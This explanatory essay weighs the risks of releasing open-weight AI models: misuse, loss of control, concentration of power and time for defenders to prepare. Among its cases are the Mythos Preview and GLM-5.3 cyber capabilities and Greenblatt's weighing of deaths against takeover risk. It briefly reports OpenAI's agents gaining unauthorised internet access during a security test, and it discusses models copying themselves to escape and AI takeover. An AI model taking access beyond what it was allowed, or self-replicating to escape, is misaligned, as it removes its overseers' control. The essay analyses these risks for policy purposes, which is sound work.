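An earlier date and a wider spread create different dangers. The risk of misuse grows with the number of people who have a capability. Loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' wishes and nobody can stop them, depends more on how capable the leading systems are and how soon they arrive. The concentration of power rises and falls with the leading developer's advantage over the others. An open-weight model that trails the frontier can therefore make misuse more likely while barely affecting the risk of losing control.

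### Misuse and the number of people who could attempt it

Suppose everyone with a certain capability has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a disaster with it. If p is that chance and n is the number of people, then:

Chance of at least one disaster in a year = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance is about 1% with ten people and about 63% with 1,000. If the capability instead arrives three months early but stays with the ten people, the chance rises by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

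The number of people with access is only a rough guide to the risk, because people are not all equally dangerous. Those who gain access through published weights include some whom a closed service would have refused. They also include defenders, whom the formula does not account for.

Some security researchers worried more about a weaker model that anyone could download than about a stronger one with restricted access. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, so a private AI agent that helps with many tasks could transform it. One criminal could manage a team of agents that break into a network and spread through it with only occasional supervision. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported similar concerns that GLM-5.2 made advanced hacking cheaper and more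 accessible.

But a model also has to be good enough to do the job. GLM-5.2 got about a third of the way through AISI's simulated network attack, so giving it to a million people would not have made them all capable attackers. The frontier also sets a limit on misuse, because nobody can spread a capability that doesn't exist yet.

### Losing control of the leading systems

Developers can lose control of a model they have never released. Commey recounts that in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents worked together and gained internet access without authorisation. Rules about publishing weights would not have prevented this, because OpenAI was running the model itself in a security test with reduced safeguards.

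If a frontier capability arrives a year early, researchers have one year less to develop ways to check a model's goals or contain it. The extra year would help only if they used it well. Some of this work requires studying capable models, so it cannot all be done in advance.

Spreading a model can also increase the risk of losing control of it once it can copy itself to new machines and keep itself running. Each careless operator would then add another chance for it to escape, much as each criminal with access adds another chance of misuse. For models that can't do this, publishing weights might reduce the risk by letting more researchers study how models behave.

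### Concentration of power

A company whose AI is far better than everyone else's could gain power over its customers, its competitors and governments. Secret progress makes this worse, because outsiders can't see how large the lead is. Open-weight models counter this power by giving people an alternative.

Commey calls the difference between what privileged and poorly resourced groups can do a "capability moat". With his illustrative rates, well-resourced adversaries would be 11 percentage points more likely than defenders to have found a substitute after a year without a release. Publishing the weights would remove this gap but also give the capability to everyone in both groups who still lacked it. A release can therefore distribute power more evenly while increasing the total amount of dangerous capability.

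AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warns of "digital feudalism", in which businesses and public agencies depend on AI they must rent from a few companies and cannot inspect or change. The US government has a similar worry about its own systems. According to Commey, a national security memorandum from June 2026 tells agencies to prevent vendors from disabling or substantially changing systems the agencies rely on for their missions. An agency that runs its own copy of a model is protected against both.

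A model that is several months behind does much less to limit what the leader alone can do, and it doesn't provide computing power. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, argued in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that American companies would stay ahead because they had the most chips and data. Open weights therefore do more to make customers less dependent than to prevent one developer from gaining a decisive lead.

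Developers' own interests complicate the argument. Commey points out that restricting access protects a company's subscription revenue even if it does nothing for security. Publishing weights can attract users and undercut a competitor, while other people are harmed by misuse.

### Time to prepare

If F is again the date a capability first exists, and W the date it becomes widely available without safeguards, then:

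Preparation time = W − F

In this invented example, the capability would normally arrive in month 12 (F) and become widely available in month 17 (W). An open-weight release can shorten the time between F and W by making W earlier. The effect of an earlier F depends on what happens to W.

| What changes | F | W | Preparation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Month 12 | Month 17 | 5 months |
| A developer publishes weights two months sooner | Month 12 | Month 15 | 3 months |
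| The frontier arrives three months sooner and followers keep the same lag | Month 9 | Month 14 | 5 months |
| The frontier arrives three months sooner but followers are no faster | Month 9 | Month 17 | 8 months |

In the third case, both dates move three months earlier, so defenders have the same amount of time between them. In the fourth, acceleration gives defenders more time to prepare if the leading developer tells them about the capability or lets them use it. The third case is probably more common, because followers learn from the leaders and can distil their models.

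Faster frontier progress can also overwhelm defenders, even if capabilities take just as long to spread. If a new dangerous capability appears every ten months and takes five months to spread, defenders can deal with one at a time. If one appears every two and a half months, they will usually be preparing for two at once.

The policy researcher Helen Toner centres her argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) on preparation time, which she calls an "adaptation buffer". Some policies target the frontier, for example by limiting how many companies can build the largest computing clusters. Others target a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice to engineer smallpox. Frontier policies can concentrate on a few very expensive projects, but the cost of reproducing any fixed capability keeps falling.

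Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants at first, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more intrusive and less effective every year. She thinks a policy of keeping dangerous AI from terrorists indefinitely would fail in the same way.

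Toner would instead use the time before a capability spreads to build defences. Against hacking, governments could train the operators of power grids and other infrastructure, use the best models for defensive software, and plan for recovery from major attacks. Against biological weapons, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and improve disease monitoring. She offers these as examples and says she is not an expert in either field.

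*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. The paper recommends adaptation to complement controls on AI, which become less practical as the number of developers grows and also block useful applications.

Toner supports temporary delays because they lengthen the buffer. Developers already keep new frontier models private, and open equivalents follow months or years later; she describes this practice as valuable. Better forecasts also help because they let defenders start work before the capability exists.

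The buffer may still be too short. Toner also warns that someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. F and W would then be almost the same date, leaving hardly any time to prepare.

She does not apply her argument to AI takeover, in which humans permanently lose control to AI systems. People have long adapted to criminals using new tools, but they have never dealt with machines more capable than themselves.

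### How long did the head start from Mythos Preview last?

Anthropic deliberately created a buffer in April 2026. It announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but gave it only to selected organisations, through a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months in cyber capabilities. Counting from the announcement, an open-weight model should have matched Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities between 7 August and 7 November, though such a large jump might have taken longer to repeat.

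Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August, 143 days after the announcement. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic wrote a month later that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's had "now arrived". Lambert, who is much less worried about open weights, also thought GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold.

GLM-5.3 still scored slightly below Mythos Preview on the cyber index that Barry used. By November, an open-weight model had therefore reproduced the kind of ability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview, but at a somewhat lower level. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November, three days before the end of the predicted period. It may be better at hacking than GLM-5.3 and may have matched Mythos Preview.

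Claims of an earlier match were about a narrower ability. SecureWorld's *Alert* said in its headline that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding bugs, but AISI and CAISI placed the model's overall cyber abilities level with those of older closed models.

The time available before 28 August varied a lot between groups:

| Who could prepare with a model of this kind | Starting date in 2026 | Days before GLM-5.3's weights |
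|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff | 24 February, first internal use | 185 |
| Organisations in Project Glasswing | 7 April | 143 |
| Customers of Claude Fable 5, with safeguards | 9 June | 80 |
| Z.ai's selected security partners | 14 August | 14 |

Even 143 days, or just under five months, was less than the 6 to 18 months that Anthropic had forecast.

The Glasswing organisations found thousands of flaws during this time, but finding flaws is quicker than fixing them. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks flaws found with AI, ranks them by urgency and passes them to defenders. According to Commey, the White House said that intake had begun but did not say how quickly the flaws were being fixed.

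In April, Chmura (2026) predicted in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* that attackers would increasingly exploit known flaws that users had not yet patched. Epoch AI's October experiment on Firefox showed that GLM-5.3 could do this. Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that October's wave of disclosures was straining the specialists who respond to attacks. Defenders had not finished preparing when the buffer ended, though they might have been worse off without it.

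The restriction may also have withheld less than it seemed to. Axios reported in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos, often more cheaply. Aisle, a security firm with a product to promote, said its own AI system had outperformed Mythos in several tests. Anthropic's decision made little difference to when people with such alternatives could find bugs, but it could still have delayed those who needed a model to turn bugs into attacks.

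### When a head start gives real protection

A head start protects people only if the defenders finish their work in time. In Commey's model, a developer first gives a model to selected defenders and publishes the weights later. He calls the interval a defender-first window. It succeeds when:

T_P < min(T_S, τ)

T_P is the time the selected defenders take to put protection in place, T_S is the time well-resourced adversaries take to find a substitute model, and τ is the time until the weights are released publicly. All three are measured from the day the defenders get access. The defenders must finish before the adversaries find a substitute and before the public release.

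If defenders complete their work at a constant rate of μ per year and adversaries find substitutes at a rate of λ per year, the probability of success is:

Probability = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The fraction is the probability that defenders finish before adversaries find a substitute if the weights never become public. The part in brackets is the probability that defenders finish or adversaries find a substitute before the release.

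Suppose defenders take six months on average (μ = 2), λ is 0.95 as in Commey's baseline, and the window lasts six months. The fraction is 2/2.95, or about 0.68, and the part in brackets is about 0.77. Multiplying them gives 0.52, so defenders have a little better than an even chance. The table shows the results for other inputs.

| Defenders' rate (μ) | Adversaries' rate (λ) | Window (τ) | Probability of success |
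|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | Two weeks | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.95 | Six months | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.95 | One year | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.95 | Unlimited | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.95 | Six months | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 4 | One year | 0.11 |

Doubling the window from six months to a year adds 12 percentage points, while doubling the defenders' speed adds 22. The last row is Commey's own example of a window that looks long but has almost no effect, because adversaries find substitutes much faster than defenders can work.

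The two-week row matches the time Z.ai gave its security partners before publishing GLM-5.3. Some fixes take only days, so they may have protected particular systems. But two weeks is far too short for most organisations to test and install updates.

The formula describes one typical defender. If 52% of hospitals protect themselves in time, attackers can still target the other 48% and every hospital that never received early access. Early access therefore needs to include many defenders and come with practical help. Commey recommends tying the release date to milestones such as tested patches and protected systems instead of a fixed number of months.

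A developer also may not control how long defenders' head start lasts. Anthropic could only guess when a comparable open-weight model would follow Mythos Preview, because Z.ai decided the date. If an adversary already has a substitute, defenders can't gain a head start on that adversary. Withholding the model then leaves defenders less protected without weakening the adversary, although it may still stop less capable criminals.

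In Commey's full comparison of 2,048 combinations of assumptions, the best policy was releasing weights immediately with safeguards in 43.6% of cases, the defender-first window in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3%, and release with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities, but they show that preferring early access followed by publication is not unusual or extreme.

### Greenblatt's weighing of deaths against takeover

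In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reached roughly the view that an open-weight release would kill many people and still be worth it. He considered models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, and compared publishing their weights with offering the models only through well-protected closed services.

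Greenblatt personally estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that publication would cause around 100,000 deaths a year on average, mostly from a small chance of a very deadly pandemic. He puts COVID-19 deaths at about 30 million and thinks such models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so his total must also include a higher probability or worse pandemics. He expects that a few well-publicized early attacks could inspire many more.

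He values each life at $1 million to $10 million and so estimates the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights are that large, so he would consider publication harmful on these grounds alone.

His view changes when he includes the risk of AI takeover, which he puts at roughly 30%. He thinks open weights reduce this risk because safety researchers outside the leading companies can retrain the models and study their internal workings. Wider access also makes the public more aware of what AI can do. He believes these benefits probably outweigh the deaths.

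Takeover dominates the result because its expected death toll is so large. Greenblatt expects AI takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average, or about 1.6 billion people. Reducing that toll by one part in 16,000 would save 100,000 lives, enough to offset a year of deaths from biological attacks. If someone expected takeover to kill only 0.1% of humanity on average, open weights would have to reduce the toll by more than 1% to offset the same number of deaths.

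But such a small effect could easily be in the opposite direction. Greenblatt acknowledges that open weights also help outside researchers make AI more capable, which he thinks is probably bad. If publication on balance raised the risk of takeover by even one part in 16,000, it would lead to more deaths in both ways. The conclusion depends on whether open weights help safety research more than they help AI development, and he does not try to prove that they do.

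His estimate also compares a world with such open-weight models to one without any. If equally dangerous weights were already public, a single developer's release would cause fewer additional deaths, so its marginal risk would be lower.

Greenblatt does not campaign for these releases, because they would cause deaths fairly directly and their benefits are uncertain. He also thinks people mainly worried about takeover should not campaign against them, partly because open weights are popular and opposing them would do a lot of political damage. He still wants companies to keep their existing safety promises, remove dangerous virology data from training and support better screening of DNA orders. He guesses that removing the data could cut the risk by half or two thirds.

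Several developments would make him more opposed to publication:

- Models become able to speed up AI research significantly, perhaps making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast.
- Models can copy themselves and survive without human help.
- Models can speed up research into new biological weapons, as well as help amateurs make known ones.
- A release reveals important training methods that other leading developers don't know.

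Faster AI research and the leak of training methods are both forms of acceleration. A model that helps an amateur make a known virus mainly spreads a danger, while one that speeds up AI research could also make the systems Greenblatt fears most arrive sooner. Greenblatt would value open weights less if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models. If developers largely solved the problem of controlling AI, he might support publishing even very capable models, depending on the remaining risk from biological weapons.

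Greenblatt was writing in 2025, when Claude Opus 4 was new. Open-weight models have since overtaken the models of that period in general ability, which brings them closer to his thresholds. His argument therefore does not automatically apply to an open-weight release in late 2026.

### Restrict dangerous releases, or keep open models at the frontier?

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues made a prominent case for restrictions in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They accept that open publication has usually been good for software and AI because it allows outside oversight, speeds up progress and spreads control. But they argue that the risks of some future models could outweigh these benefits, and that developers should not openly publish those models, "at least not initially". They recommend looking for other ways to share them.

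A delay can give defenders time to prepare even if the model eventually becomes public. Seger and colleagues count faster progress as a benefit of openness, but someone who fears losing control of the leading systems might see it as a drawback.

The commentary in AI Frontiers objects to making this delay a general rule. It describes a growing consensus that companies should publish the weights only of models behind the frontier and keep their best models closed. OpenAI, for example, approved gpt-oss partly because the models were weaker than its closed ones. The commentary argues that this approach would make everyone depend on a few companies for the most useful AI, and that nobody has demonstrated the risks used to justify it.

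The commentary would allow powerful open models by default and restrict them only when the danger is unacceptable and cheaper measures can't reduce it. Banks can block suspicious payments, for example, and DNA suppliers can refuse dangerous orders. It would accept outside testing before release and a written explanation of the developer's decision. The commentary also concedes that open models are easier to misuse and may be impossible to withdraw.

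The commentary, published in August 2025, said that the best models gave attackers only negligible advantages. That claim is harder to defend after Epoch AI's experiment on Firefox. But the commentary's argument about dependence does not assume that AI is harmless, and it becomes stronger as more of the economy uses AI.

Both positions accept some restrictions. Seger and colleagues want to restrict only models that are dangerous enough, and the commentary would allow restrictions on models that pose unacceptable risks. They differ mostly over what to do when the evidence is uncertain. Publishing a model too early can't be undone, which favours waiting when the possible harm is catastrophic. But a rule that keeps every open model behind the frontier would restrict many that pose no such danger, and it would still allow dangerous ones to be released once the frontier had moved on.

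### The American debate in 2026

American supporters of restrictions mostly argued about diffusion. On 17 August, three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with cyber skills at or near the state of the art, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Fasano and colleagues wrote that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increased the capabilities available to malicious users, but added that defenders could benefit too. Both arguments would hold if GLM-5.3 was dangerous and available to people who had lacked anything similar, even if it was not the best model in the world.

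Supporters of open weights replied that attackers would soon have such models anyway and that defenders needed them. Clem Delangue heads Hugging Face, a company that depends on people sharing models. He pointed to its use of GLM-5.2 during the July break-in and said systems that stop one attack can help prevent millions more. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* called this overstated.

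Lambert made a more limited claim, that an accidental release of Mythos's weights in April would have been "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". He meant that familiar kinds of attack would have increased sooner. The release would not have changed F, since Mythos already existed. He argued that diffusion would have been painful but manageable, and later wrote that "fine" may have been the wrong word for the disruption ahead.

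Others argued that the government could not stop the spread, whether or not it was desirable. A column in Lawfare called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and said governments should focus on improving cybersecurity. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* pointed to the decades of diplomacy, inspections and even military confrontation needed to limit nuclear weapons. Those efforts could work at all because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, a scarce physical material.

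These objections are strongest against permanent bans. A delay of five months doesn't require the government to control every copy of a model forever, and defenders can do useful work in that time. But an American rule could not have delayed GLM-5.3, since Z.ai is a Chinese company. The rule might have left American defenders more dependent on Chinese models, because American developers could not publish equivalents.

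The federal government tried to encourage diffusion at home while slowing competitors at the frontier. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported open-weight models and wider access to computing, but called for stricter enforcement of controls on advanced chips. Toner's distinction explains how these policies can fit together. Chip controls can't stop someone from running a small model on a few processors at home, but they can make it harder to assemble the large clusters used to train frontier models. They may delay future open-weight models from China, but they don't affect weights that are already public.

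People confused the debate when they used one danger to argue for policies aimed at another. Toner wrote in 2025 that many supporters of nonproliferation talk about terrorists, perhaps because terrorism sounds more respectable, but are at least as worried about AI takeover. When she questioned them, they often wanted only to delay open releases by a year or two and prevent China from stealing American models. If takeover is their main concern, restricting open-weight models that lag behind the frontier is a poor substitute for controls on the leading developers, whose most capable systems may never be released.
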